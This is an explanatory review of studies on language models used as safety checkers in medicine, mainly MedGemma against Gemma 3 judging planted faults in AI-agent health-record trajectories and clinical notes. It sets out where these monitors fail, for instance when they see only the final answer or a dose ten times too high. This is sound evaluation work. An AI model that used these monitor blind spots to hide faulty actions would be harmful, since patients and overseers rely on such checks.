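# Does domain fine-tuning make language models better at detecting safety violations?

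## What is a safety checker, and what does domain fine-tuning change in one?

A safety checker is a model or program that reads an answer, order or record and reports whether it violates a safety requirement. In medicine, it might check a prescription, a clinical note, a chatbot's reply to a patient, or the orders that an AI agent places in an electronic health record. Some checkers apply fixed rules written by a programmer. Many newer ones are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can handle free text that no rule covers.

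Most of these models are general-purpose, meaning their developers trained them on all kinds of text. Domain fine-tuning trains such a model further on material from one field. For instance, Google made MedGemma by training its general-purpose Gemma 3 model further on medical questions and images. Whether medical training helps a model catch more medical errors depends a good deal on what the training consisted of and on the kind of error.

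### What a checker receives and returns

The simplest safety checker is a language model with a prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) includes a typical prompt for guardrails, which are models trained to label user prompts or model answers as safe or unsafe. It lists categories of unsafe content, includes a conversation, and asks the model to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its reply. If the model writes "unsafe", it names the violated categories on the second line.

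Some newer checkers take the standard as an input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that label content according to a written policy supplied by the user. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for this task, requires models to list every rule that a conversation violates. Fine-tuned guard models cannot produce such a list, so the benchmark tests them on one rule at a time and combines their yes-or-no answers.

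Medical checking needs more context than this. The LingSante MedGuard Team's *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a guardrail for medical answers, writes the task as a function:

(ŷ, ẑ) = G(r, c, s)

Here r is the response under review and c is the available context, such as the patient's history and other medicines. The scope s specifies which criteria apply. The guardrail G returns a label ŷ (0 for safe, 1 for unsafe) and a written reason ẑ. The same recommendation can be safe for one patient and unsafe for another, because c differs. The team also assigns "unsafe" whenever missing or conflicting information leaves a material concern open, so an "unsafe" label does not always mean the response contains an error.

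An AI agent leaves a longer record, called its trajectory, which contains its reasoning, its tool calls, the hospital system's replies and its final answer. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) gave language models trajectories from a simulated health record system. The models had to report whether each trajectory was unsafe, how confident they were, which step went wrong and the type of fault. Medical training can't help a checker detect an error that leaves no trace in what it receives. For example, a checker that sees only the final answer can't distinguish an agent that skipped a blood test from one that did the test and gave the same answer.

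Checking a statement is also a different task from producing one. To name the capital of France, a model has to produce "Paris" out of its whole vocabulary, but to confirm that Paris is the capital, it only has to choose between yes and no. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared the two abilities by teaching eight open models invented facts, including made-up cures for made-up diseases. The training text stated each fact plainly and contained no questions. The models could confirm a fact and reject a false variant before they could state the fact themselves, and their ability to check facts held up better under later training on unrelated material than their ability to state them.

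A medical checker updated by further training may still accept outdated answers. When the researchers changed the answer to a fact and trained models on the new version, the models stated the new answer but kept confirming the old one. In the same way, a model trained on a lowered dose limit could state the new limit and still approve an order written to the old one. The experiments covered only isolated facts, though, and checking a real prescription usually means combining several.

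### Four ways to specialise a model, and two reasons to do it

Continued pretraining trains the model further on predicting the next word, this time using text from the field. It mostly changes the vocabulary and facts the model can draw on. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, filtered 7.3 million German medical documents out of a web crawl and trained three general-purpose models on them. The average score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 59.1% to 64.9% across German medical tests. The models also lost some of their ability to follow instructions, and the team blended each one with its original version to recover part of it. That loss would matter in a checker, which has to stick to the scope and output format in its instructions.

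Supervised fine-tuning works with pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For an input x and a target output made of tokens (word fragments) u₁, u₂ and so on, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(uₜ | x, u₁ … uₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning makes each token of the target more probable, given the input and the tokens before it. The model gets better at the task the targets come from, such as answering exam questions or giving verdicts on prescriptions.

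In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, a scoring rule rewards or penalises them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so no target text is needed. The LingSante MedGuard Team used it to train a component that looks up evidence before judging a medical answer. The scoring rule gave 1.1 points for a correct verdict in the right format, and deducted 0.15 for a wrong verdict and 0.75 for a malformed one. It also gave a small bonus for searching, but no separate reward for interpreting the evidence correctly along the way. This kind of training changes how a model approaches a task, towards whatever raises the score.

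Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the student on the teacher's probabilities over 256 sampled candidates for every token, which carry more information than a single right answer. Some of the teachers were medical specialists and one was a large general model, so a student can improve for reasons that have little to do with medicine.

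Any of these methods can serve either of two aims, which are easy to confuse. One is to teach the model about the field, such as what a drug does or what a laboratory value means. The other is to teach it to label violations, including what counts as a violation and what to do when information is missing.

MedGemma's fine-tuning teaches it medical knowledge. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists the text training data as about 183,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, some 9,000 in the style of the US licensing exam, several smaller question sets and 200,000 synthetic questions. None of these is a set of orders or answers with the violations marked. MedGemma is therefore a medical model, meaning one fine-tuned on medical text, questions or reasoning but not specifically to detect violations.

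Each scenario in MedGuard's prescription data, by contrast, presents one patient consultation with a pair of candidate drugs for the same complaint. The drug labelled "unsafe" interacts with a medicine the patient already takes, while the one labelled "safe" has no known interaction. MedGuard has 10,000 of these pairs for interactions alone. A model that learns from labelled violations in one field is called a domain guardrail.

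Training can achieve one of these two aims without the other. While training a component to spot unsupported medical claims, the LingSante MedGuard Team noticed that the model sometimes picked out the right evidence and explained it reasonably, but then gave the wrong verdict. They added a term to the training objective that applies only to the verdict. A model can also learn to label without specializing in a field. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard models to apply written policies on any subject.

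### Single items, combinations and steps

Safety requirements differ in how much of a record a checker must look at.

- A single-item property is a test p(x) that applies to one item x at a time. The record passes if p(x) holds for every item. The maximum dose of one drug is an example.
- A cross-item property depends on two or more items together. It may be a relation r(x, y), such as "x and y interact", that must hold for no pair. It may also be a sum, Σ d(x) ≤ L, where d(x) is the amount of some ingredient in item x and L is the limit.
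- A multi-step property is a cross-item property about the order or presence of steps. For every order at time t, say, there must be a laboratory check at some earlier time s < t.

Take a patient with a prescription for paracetamol, 1 g four times a day, and a limit of 4 g a day. The prescription supplies exactly 4 g and passes. Another doctor then adds a combination tablet of paracetamol and codeine for back pain. At eight tablets a day, with 500 mg of paracetamol in each, it supplies 4 g as well, and it passes too. Together they come to 8 g, twice the limit:

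d(x₁) = 4 ≤ 4 and d(x₂) = 4 ≤ 4, but d(x₁) + d(x₂) = 8 > 4

The two separate verdicts are not enough to catch this, however they are combined, because two prescriptions of 1 g a day each would also both pass, and their total of 2 g is well within the limit. The checker has to carry the amounts forward and add them. It also has to recognise paracetamol in a product whose brand name may not mention it, and medical knowledge helps with that. A model could be good at recognising the ingredient and poor at adding the amounts, or the reverse.

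Suppose the patient also takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Prolonged regular use of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect, so r(paracetamol, warfarin) would hold even if the paracetamol total stayed below 4 g. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of medicines, so a patient on ten medicines has 45 pairs to check in addition to the ten single items.

Finally, suppose the clinic's protocol requires a clotting test before anyone renews the warfarin, and the record shows a renewal with no test before it. Even if the drug, dose and patient are right, the missing test is a violation, and a checker can find it only by comparing the record with the sequence the protocol requires.

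Existing tests include each kind. Ghafouri's faulty trajectories include potassium and magnesium doses multiplied or divided by ten, an error often visible on the order itself. They also include 38 cases missing the laboratory lookup that must precede an order. MedGuard's drug pairs test a cross-item relation, since neither the old medicine nor the new one is wrong alone.

### Counting hits and false alarms

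Researchers test a checker on cases they already know to be correct or in violation. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and sensitivity S, 2PS / (P + S), which is low whenever either is low.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used GPT-5.4-nano, a general-purpose model, to flag medical answers that committed to a diagnosis or treatment on too little information. Three physicians rated a sample of the answers without seeing the checker's verdicts, and 66 answers were clear enough to count. The split of the safe answers below is calculated from the reported specificity (the share of safe answers passed) of 0.55.

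| Physicians' majority view | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Safe | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Total | 33 | 33 | 66 |

The checker flags all six unsafe answers, so its sensitivity is 100%, but it also flags 27 of the 60 safe answers, a false-alarm rate of 45%. Only 6 of its 33 flags are correct, so its precision is about 18%, and its F1 is 0.31. With only six unsafe answers in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 61%. Accuracy would be an even worse guide, because a checker that passed every answer would be right on 60 of the 66 without catching any unsafe ones.

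Precision also depends on how common violations are. If a share π of cases contains a violation and the false-alarm rate is F, then

P = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F)

Ghafouri calculated that, for the strongest checker in the trajectory study, 63% of warnings would be right if 5% of trajectories contained a fault, and only 25% if 1% did. F1 also depends on how common faults are, so F1 scores from tests with different proportions of violations cannot be compared directly. On a test where half the cases are violations, a checker that flags every case gets an F1 of 0.67.

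Checkers also differ in their threshold for flagging an answer. Afrasyab had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, score the same answers as GPT-5.4-nano. Of 3,534 answers, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 that Sonnet passed, while Sonnet flagged 15 that GPT-5.4-nano passed. In a separate sample of these disagreements, the two physicians whose ratings were reliable sided with Sonnet on all 46 answers they could judge. Fine-tuning can also shift the threshold, and a model that simply flags more will gain sensitivity without recognising anything new. When Ghafouri's checkers saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of entirely correct trajectories. Paired discrimination (Δ) accounts for this by measuring how much more often a checker flags a faulty case than its correct original.

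### Why the comparison needs a matched pair

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a comparison must keep everything else the same. The closest way to do this is to give the same test to a matched pair, which is a fine-tuned model and a general-purpose model of the same family and size. MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B, with 27 billion parameters each, are such a pair.

How good a fine-tuned model looks depends heavily on the model it is compared with. In Google's 2025 figures for the text questions of MedXpertQA, a hard medical benchmark, MedGemma 27B scored 25.7% and Gemma 3 27B scored 15.7%, which suggests that the medical training helped. In Google's 2026 figures, obtained with revised prompts, the same MedGemma scored 21.8% and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the company's large general-purpose models, scored 78.2%. The 2026 comparison provides almost no evidence about whether medical training helps,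 because the models also differ in size, generation and much else.

The German experiment can mislead in the same way. After its medical training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored lower than a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with no medical training, which averaged 71.9%. Doll and colleagues also trained that Mistral model on the medical documents, and it gained only 1.6 points. Stronger models may gain less from such material, but three models are too few to settle that.

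Even comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can mislead if the two are tested differently. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing-exam questions, Google reported 87.7% for MedGemma 27B and 74.9% for Gemma 3 27B, but MedGemma's score used test-time scaling, which is extra computation while answering. The choice of prompt can also favor one model. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong and Garg (2024) compared seven medical language models with the base models they were built from, tuning the prompt separately for each model and accounting for statistical uncertainty. Nearly all the medical models failed to consistently outperform their base models at answering medical questions.

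*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024), an extended version of that work, added questions about clinical notes. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better than their base models in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did significantly worse in 56.7%. Those models are now old, and MedGemma's exam scores suggest that newer training methods can do better. All of these results come from question answering, which is a different task from detecting safety violations.

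A matched pair tests a whole training recipe, so it doesn't show which part of the recipe caused any difference. It also doesn't settle which model a hospital should buy. For that decision, the right comparison may be between a small medical model and the best general-purpose model available.

### How far healthcare already relies on model checkers

Healthcare researchers have quickly taken up language models as checkers. For *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to January 2026 in which one language model evaluates another's output. They found 49, with one from 2023, 12 from 2024 and 36 from 2025 or later. Of these, 37 used the judging model to evaluate or benchmark other models, nine built it into a system of cooperating agents, and three used its scores to train another model. Only one study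 had reached production use and four had reached a prototype, so this work is still mostly research.

Validation of these judges has been limited. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. In 36 studies, nobody tested the judge for bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for models of its own family. GPT models served as judges in 36 studies and were the only judges in 27. Li and colleagues warn that when a judge and the system under review come from the same family, they can share the same gaps in knowledge, and their agreement will then look like accuracy. Their proposed framework, MedJUDGE, calls for more validation where clinical risk is higher and puts medication safety alerts in the highest tier.

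Agreement with human experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation but from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. Part of this shortfall arises because the experts disagree with each other. In one large benchmark, a panel of models agreed with clinicians at 0.47, while clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43. A low score on such a task may therefore reflect inconsistency in the experts' judgments as much as errors by the checker.

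In 43 of the 49 studies, the judge had no medical specialisation. In some of the other six, researchers only prompted a general-purpose model to act as an expert, which doesn't change the model itself.

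## Does a medically fine-tuned model detect clinical errors better than its general-purpose counterpart?

Two 2026 studies compared the medical model MedGemma 27B with its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, as safety checkers and got opposite results. Ghafouri tested them on the trajectories of AI agents working in a health record system, and the medical model detected fewer faults. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti) tested them on short clinical notes, and the medical model was better at telling faulty notes from correct ones, though neither model was good at it. Medical fine-tuning therefore doesn't have a consistent effect on error detection.

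### Planting faults in an agent's trajectory

Ghafouri started from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for AI agents. The agents can look up information and submit orders in a simulated record system with data on 100 de-identified patients. Only three of the original tasks require a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 in which a patient needs potassium or magnesium.

Two general-purpose models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted every task twice, producing 1,260 runs. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and stricter rules covering the patient's identity, the dose, the required laboratory checks and the values reported. Where no suitable run existed, Ghafouri wrote a correct trajectory from the benchmark's reference solution. This gave 193 verified trajectories, 137 from the models' runs and 56 written by Ghafouri.

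The next step comes from software testing, where engineers plant bugs in a program to see whether their tests catch them. Ghafouri made 416 copies of the verified trajectories and put one fault in each, such as an order for the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as a trailing zero on a reported number, to test whether a judge reacts to the clinical fault or to any change. The harmless edits made little difference to the results.

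Six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) then acted as judges. Besides the matched pair, they were Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B. A judge saw one trajectory at a time, never a faulty copy next to its original, and received one of four views:

- the task and the agent's final answer
- the same, plus the agent's tool calls
- the same, plus the record system's replies to those calls
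- the same, plus the agent's reasoning

Ghafouri also varied the judges' instructions. Some were to give an overall verdict, some were to check each step, and some included a clinical safety checklist. The judges gave 32,112 verdicts in total.

### Why the study measures paired discrimination

Each faulty copy forms a pair with its correct original. If n is the number of pairs, a judge's verdicts sort them into four groups:

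| | Original flagged | Original passed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty copy flagged | b₁₁ | b₁₀ |
| Faulty copy passed | b₀₁ | b₀₀ |

In these terms, the judge's sensitivity S and its false-alarm rate F within the pairs are:

S = (b₁₁ + b₁₀) / n

F = (b₁₁ + b₀₁) / n

Paired discrimination is the difference between them:

Δ = S − F = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

The pairs in which the judge flags both versions, b₁₁, cancel out. A judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%, but all its pairs are in b₁₁ and its Δ is 0. A judge that flags 70% of trajectories at random has a sensitivity of about 70%, and its Δ is also about 0. To score well, a judge has to flag the faulty copy and pass the original. (F counts an original once for every copy made from it, so Δ can differ by a few points from sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate over the 193 originals.)

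Sensitivity alone can make a judge look good at catching dangerous errors when it is not. In the answer-only view, judges could not detect any of the 12 most severe faults in Ghafouri's set, because all 12 left the agent's final answer unchanged. Under the overall-verdict instruction, the judges still flagged 89% of them. But they also flagged 56% of correct trajectories, and for faults that left the answer unchanged their Δ was −0.01, close to the 0 expected from a judge that receives the same input for both versions.

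### The matched pair on agent trajectories

With the full trajectory and an instruction to check each step, the six judges averaged a Δ of 0.75. The matched pair scored as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.86) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.79) |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 3% |
| Most severe faults missed | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
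| Paired AUROC | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Both models flagged 3% of correct trajectories, so MedGemma's lower sensitivity was not offset by fewer false alarms. MedGemma also had a lower AUROC (last row), which measures how well a model's confidence scores rank faulty trajectories above correct ones across all thresholds. MedGemma would therefore probably remain behind if a hospital adjusted its threshold for flagging.

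MedGemma missed four severe faults, all of them orders with a dose ten times too high. The test contained nine such orders, and the other five judges, including the much smaller Qwen3 8B, each caught all nine. This is the most worrying result in the study, because a tenfold overdose of potassium can kill, and a medical model might seem especially suited to catch one. But the result rests on very few cases, so the confidence interval for the share of severe faults that MedGemma misses runs from 8% to 67%.

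The difference in Δ between the two models was −0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to −0.02, and Ghafouri reports p < 0.001. It would be easy to read that p-value as overwhelming evidence that MedGemma is worse. However, the planned test was one of non-superiority, with a margin of 0.05. Its null hypothesis was that medical tuning brings a gain of at least that size:

H₀: Δ(MedGemma) − Δ(Gemma 3) ≥ 0.05

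The width of the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.03. The estimate is therefore more than four standard errors below the margin of 0.05, which fits the reported p-value. It is about 2.6 standard errors below zero, so a two-sided test of whether the models differ would give a p-value of roughly 0.01. This is very strong evidence that MedGemma wasn't better by a useful amount on this test, and fairly good evidence that it was worse. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the interval includes values as small as 0.02.

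Other choices mattered more than medical tuning. When Ghafouri added the record system's replies to the tool calls, average Δ rose by 0.39, nearly five times the difference between MedGemma and Gemma. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The judges flagged 39% of correct trajectories when given only the tool calls, and 7% when also given the replies. A judge that sees an order for potassium but not the patient's potassium level can't tell whether the order is justified, and these judges tended to flag such orders. Model size mattered too. Qwen3 scored 0.67 at 8 billion parameters and 0.81 at 32 billion. Changing the instructions moved Δ by at most 0.10 when the judge saw the same information, and adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall improvement.

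The study includes only one matched pair, so its result may reflect something particular to MedGemma's training. All the trajectories come from one simulated record system, the tasks are fairly short, and each faulty copy has a single planted fault. Of the 34 verified trajectories that contain a medication order, 32 are scripted, so most dose faults were planted in tidier records than real agents leave. Ghafouri assigned the levels of potential harm by rule, and no clinician reviewed them. The judges were slightly inconsistent, giving the same verdict on a repeat run 93.4% of the time. Detection also varied a good deal between fault types, which the overall Δ doesn't show.

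### How many warnings would be real

More than two-thirds of the trajectories in this test contain a fault or a harmless edit, and faults in a working clinic would presumably be much rarer. Ghafouri's estimate that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real at a fault rate of 1%, and 63% at a rate of 5%, can be reproduced from Gemma's scores. Its false-alarm rate of 3% is a rounded figure, and five false alarms among the 193 originals (2.6%) gives the right answer. For 10,000 trajectories, the calculation is:

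| | 1% faulty | 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty trajectories | 100 | 500 |
| Faulty trajectories flagged (85%) | 85 | 425 |
| Correct trajectories flagged (2.6%) | 256 | 246 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 25% | 63% |

If MedGemma also raised five false alarms, the corresponding shares would be 23% and 61%. A clinician reading the warnings would hardly notice a difference between the two models, because they differ in how many faults they miss. At a fault rate of 5%, out of every 10,000 trajectories, MedGemma would miss 110 faulty ones and Gemma would miss 75.

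When faults are rare, the share of warnings that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on sensitivity. The judge with the highest sensitivity, gpt-oss 120B, caught 96% of faults but also flagged 14% of correct trajectories. At a fault rate of 1%, only about 6% of its warnings would be real. The smaller gpt-oss 20B caught 71% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same fault rate, at least 40% of its warnings would be real. Yet it has the lower Δ, 0.69 against 0.77, so a hospital can't choose between the judges on Δ alone. The choice also depends on how common faults are and how much harm a missed fault would do.

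Test sets with many violations can make a checker look much more precise than it would be in practice. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o check proposed treatments in 500 synthetic lung cancer cases. In 36% of the cases, the evidence didn't support the treatment. With a checklist in its prompt, GPT-4o caught 98% of the unsupported treatments, and three-quarters of its "unsupported" labels were correct. If only 5% of treatments were unsupported and the error rates stayed the same, only about 22% of those labels would be correct. About half of the wrong labels were for treatments that had good evidence but needed an oncologist's review, for instance because the patient was very frail.

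### Errors in clinical notes

Checking a note is simpler than checking a trajectory, since the note is short and all the evidence is in one place. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first public benchmark for checking notes, with 3,848 clinical texts that are each either correct or contain exactly one error. The error concerns the diagnosis, the next step in management, the treatment, the choice of drug or the organism causing an infection.

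Most of the texts started as questions from medical board exams. Annotators wrote the right answer into the patient's story to make a correct note, and a wrong answer to make a faulty one. In one example, a 35-year-old woman has had pain and stiffness in her hands since shortly after a minor respiratory infection, and the note says that she receives methotrexate when it should say prednisone. The sentence reads fine on its own, so a checker has to judge the treatment against the rest of the story.

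The other 488 texts are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems. Medical students planted errors in half of them, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A reader could therefore find some of these errors by looking for inconsistencies, relying less on outside knowledge.

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly classified 70.2% of the 925 test notes as faulty or correct. Two doctors who together reviewed 569 of the notes scored 79.6% and 71.6%, so even experts often disagreed with the answer key. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Train-Time and Test-Time Computation in Large Language Models for Error Detection*, later tested eight models on the exam-based notes, using a stricter standard that also required naming the faulty sentence and the type of error. GPT-4 scored 47.7%,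 and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 62.9%. A statistical combination of several models scored 69.0%.

Neither study tested a medical model, so neither can show what medical fine-tuning does. MEDEC is also narrow. *MEDIC* (2024), a wider evaluation of clinical models, lists its single error per note as a limitation, and *MedErrBench* (2026) notes that research on clinical error detection relies mostly on this one English-language dataset.

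### The same matched pair on notes

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open-weight models, five of them medical, on the exam-based notes from MEDEC, the English and Chinese notes from MedErrBench, and a Japanese test called MedRECT. They ran every model on each set four times, with two prompts and two ways of generating text. One prompt was neutral, and the other told the model to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous.

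As in Ghafouri's study, each faulty note has a correct counterpart, and the model sees only one of them at a time. Zhang and Beheshti mainly measure the share of pairs in which the model gets both notes right. This share is b₁₀/n in the notation above, while Δ also subtracts the share of pairs in which the model gets both wrong. MedGemma 27B got both notes right in 23.1% of pairs, compared with 10.2% for Gemma 3 27B.

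Tossing a coin for each note would get both notes right in 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models scored below that. That doesn't necessarily mean they did worse than guessing, because random guesses that favour one answer also score below 25%. A checker that flags 90% of notes at random gets both right in only 9% of pairs (0.9 × 0.1), because it usually gives both notes the same verdict. The score can't exceed the lower of the share of faulty notes flagged and the share of correct notes passed, so a strong tendency towards either answer keeps it low.

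Δ separates that tendency from real discrimination. The Δ values below are calculated from each model's average sensitivity and false-alarm rate over all 16 runs:

| Medical model | General-purpose model | Both notes right (medical / general) | Δ (medical / general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% / 10.2% | 0.172 / 0.062 |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 15.0% / 4.6% | 0.051 / 0.014 |
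| UltraMedical 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% / 20.0% | 0.205 / 0.150 |
| UltraMedical 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% / 14.6% | 0.084 / 0.054 |
| MediPhi 4B | Phi-4-mini | 10.7% / 12.7% | 0.028 / 0.045 |

The medical model does better in four of the five comparisons on each measure. Two of the comparisons are imperfect because they match UltraMedical models, which build on Llama 3, with general-purpose models from the later Llama 3.1. If anything, this should put the medical models at a disadvantage, but they still did better.

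For the 27B pair, medical tuning raised Δ on notes by 0.11, somewhat more than the loss of 0.08 that Ghafouri found on trajectories. But MedGemma's Δ is still only 0.17 on notes, compared with 0.73 on trajectories, so medical tuning only slightly improved a very poor checker of notes.

The advantage also depends on the prompt. On the MEDEC notes, with the neutral prompt and no random sampling, MedGemma flagged 84% of faulty notes and 65% of correct ones. Gemma flagged 94% and 92%, so it barely distinguished them. With the cautious prompt, MedGemma's figures dropped to 19% and 8%, and Gemma's to 46% and 37%. MedGemma's advantage in Δ shrank from 0.17 to about 0.02. MedGemma discriminated better in 14 of the 16 combinations of test set, prompt and sampling method. The two exceptions were both on Chinese notes with the cautious prompt.

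Neither prompt makes MedGemma a usable checker of such notes. If 5% of notes contained an error, then with the neutral prompt only about 6% of its warnings would be correct. The cautious prompt would raise that to about 11%, but MedGemma would then miss four out of five errors.

A hospital that compared a medical model with its general-purpose counterpart on F1 alone could easily pick the one that is worse at telling notes with errors from correct ones. On MEDEC, the three models with the highest F1 scores (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B) got the smallest shares of pairs right. They flagged nearly every note, which gives a high F1 score when about half of the notes contain an error.

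In many of the failures, the models located the error but also flagged the corresponding sentence in the correct note. Zhang and Beheshti had each model quote the text it considered wrong. In the MEDEC pairs where a model flagged both notes, its quotation from the faulty note matched the planted error 69% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for a sentence picked at random.

Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini, a small general-purpose reasoning model, on the MEDEC notes. It got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open-weight model, UltraMedical 70B. This result comes from one model on one test set, and the notes could have been in its training data. Still, GPT-5 mini, which is newer and has no declared medical specialisation, improved on Gemma far more than MedGemma did.

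### Why the two results may differ

One likely reason is that MedGemma flags less than Gemma in both studies. On notes, averaged over all runs, Gemma flagged 85% of the faulty ones and 79% of the correct ones, while MedGemma flagged 61% and 44%. MedGemma's detection rate was therefore 24 points lower, but its false-alarm rate was 35 points lower. On trajectories, Gemma's false-alarm rate was only 3%, so flagging less could avoid few false alarms and would mostly lose detections.

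A change of threshold can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't lower MedGemma's AUROC on trajectories or let it rank the notes better. The kind of error probably matters as well. Most faulty notes contain a wrong answer to an exam question, and Google trained MedGemma on such questions. To recognise that methotrexate is the wrong drug for the woman with painful hands, a model needs to know how doctors treat her condition. Many of the faults planted in trajectories instead require checks that exam questions give a model little practice at, such as comparing the patient number in an order with the one in the task. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

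Familiarity with the test may also have helped MedGemma. MEDEC takes its exam questions from MedQA, and MedGemma's training included questions in the same style, so it may have included some of the same patient cases in another form. However, MedGemma's lead was even larger on the Japanese notes, where it got both notes right in 28.5% of pairs and Gemma did so in 7.1%. Memorised American exam questions are unlikely to explain this larger lead.

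For someone choosing a checker, Zhang and Beheshti's study gives more evidence about medical tuning in general because it covers five model pairs and four test sets. Ghafouri's study has only one pair, but it concerns the actions of AI agents, where the judges discriminate well enough for the choice between them to matter.

### Other tests of medical models

Few other researchers have compared medical and general-purpose models as checkers, since a review by Li and colleagues showed that most healthcare studies use a general-purpose judge. One exception is *MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark of 10,000 medical questions with false answers written to sound plausible. The paper reports that general-purpose models can outperform medically fine-tuned ones at spotting these answers when the prompt supplies the relevant medical knowledge. This suggests that any advantage a medical model has comes partly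 from facts that a hospital could put in the prompt instead. Letting the models reply "not sure" also made their flags more precise.

A medical model scored well in another test, but the result offers little basis for comparison. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), Diekmann and colleagues had five open models check answers to 270 health questions for eight aspects of safety. The medical model OpenBioLLM-70B agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on whether an answer left out something important. Raw agreement like this can be high simply because most answers fall into the same category.

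*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence in favour of medical models. It tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. On the 19 benchmarks whose answers a program can verify, MedGemma 27B had an average win rate of 0.502 against the other models, compared with 0.461 for its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 27B. Medical training raised the 4B version's win rate from 0.321 to 0.378. AntAngelMed reached 0.552, compared with 0.517 for Ling Flash 2.0, the general-purpose model it was built from.

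Baichuan-M3, the largest of the medical models, scored slightly below its general-purpose counterpart on the verifiable benchmarks (0.598 against 0.603) but above it on the open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). Newer general-purpose models also catch up quickly. Baichuan-M2 beat the older Qwen model it was built on, but the newer Qwen3 30B-A3B narrowly beat Baichuan-M2 on the verifiable benchmarks.

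The Medmarks suite includes MEDEC, but most of its tests involve question answering. The averages therefore mainly show that medical training still improves medical question answering, and Ghafouri's results show that this improvement doesn't always carry over to checking. Warner and colleagues also noticed that medically fine-tuned models and smaller models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions. They wrote a grading program that could recognise correct answers in unexpected forms. Anyone connecting a checker to a hospital's software would have to do something similar or risk losing correct verdicts.

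Training on expert judgments, with no additional medical text, has produced a more consistent gain. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) describes PrecepTron, a judge made by fine-tuning the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B on scores that physicians had given to answers about clinical cases. The fine-tuning required scored answers from only 2 to 46 cases per task. It used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

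PrecepTron agreed with physicians more often than its base model did on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, agreement rose from 82% to 92%, the same as between physicians. Putting five of the scored examples in the base model's prompt didn't have the same effect, and on one task reduced agreement from 76% to 67%. Without a step that balanced high and low scores in the training examples, the model drifted towards the most common scores, and on one task its chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.72 to 0.51, even though raw agreement hardly changed.

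That comparison tests a different kind of fine-tuning from MedGemma's. PrecepTron learned how a particular group of physicians applies a scoring guide, while MedGemma learned to answer medical questions. PrecepTron also didn't improve on every measure. On real emergency cases, its chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.68 to 0.60, although its raw agreement rose. Finally, PrecepTron grades the quality of diagnoses and management plans, and a model can learn to do that well without learning to detect that an order has gone to the wrong patient.

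## Does medical fine-tuning make a model's own answers safer?

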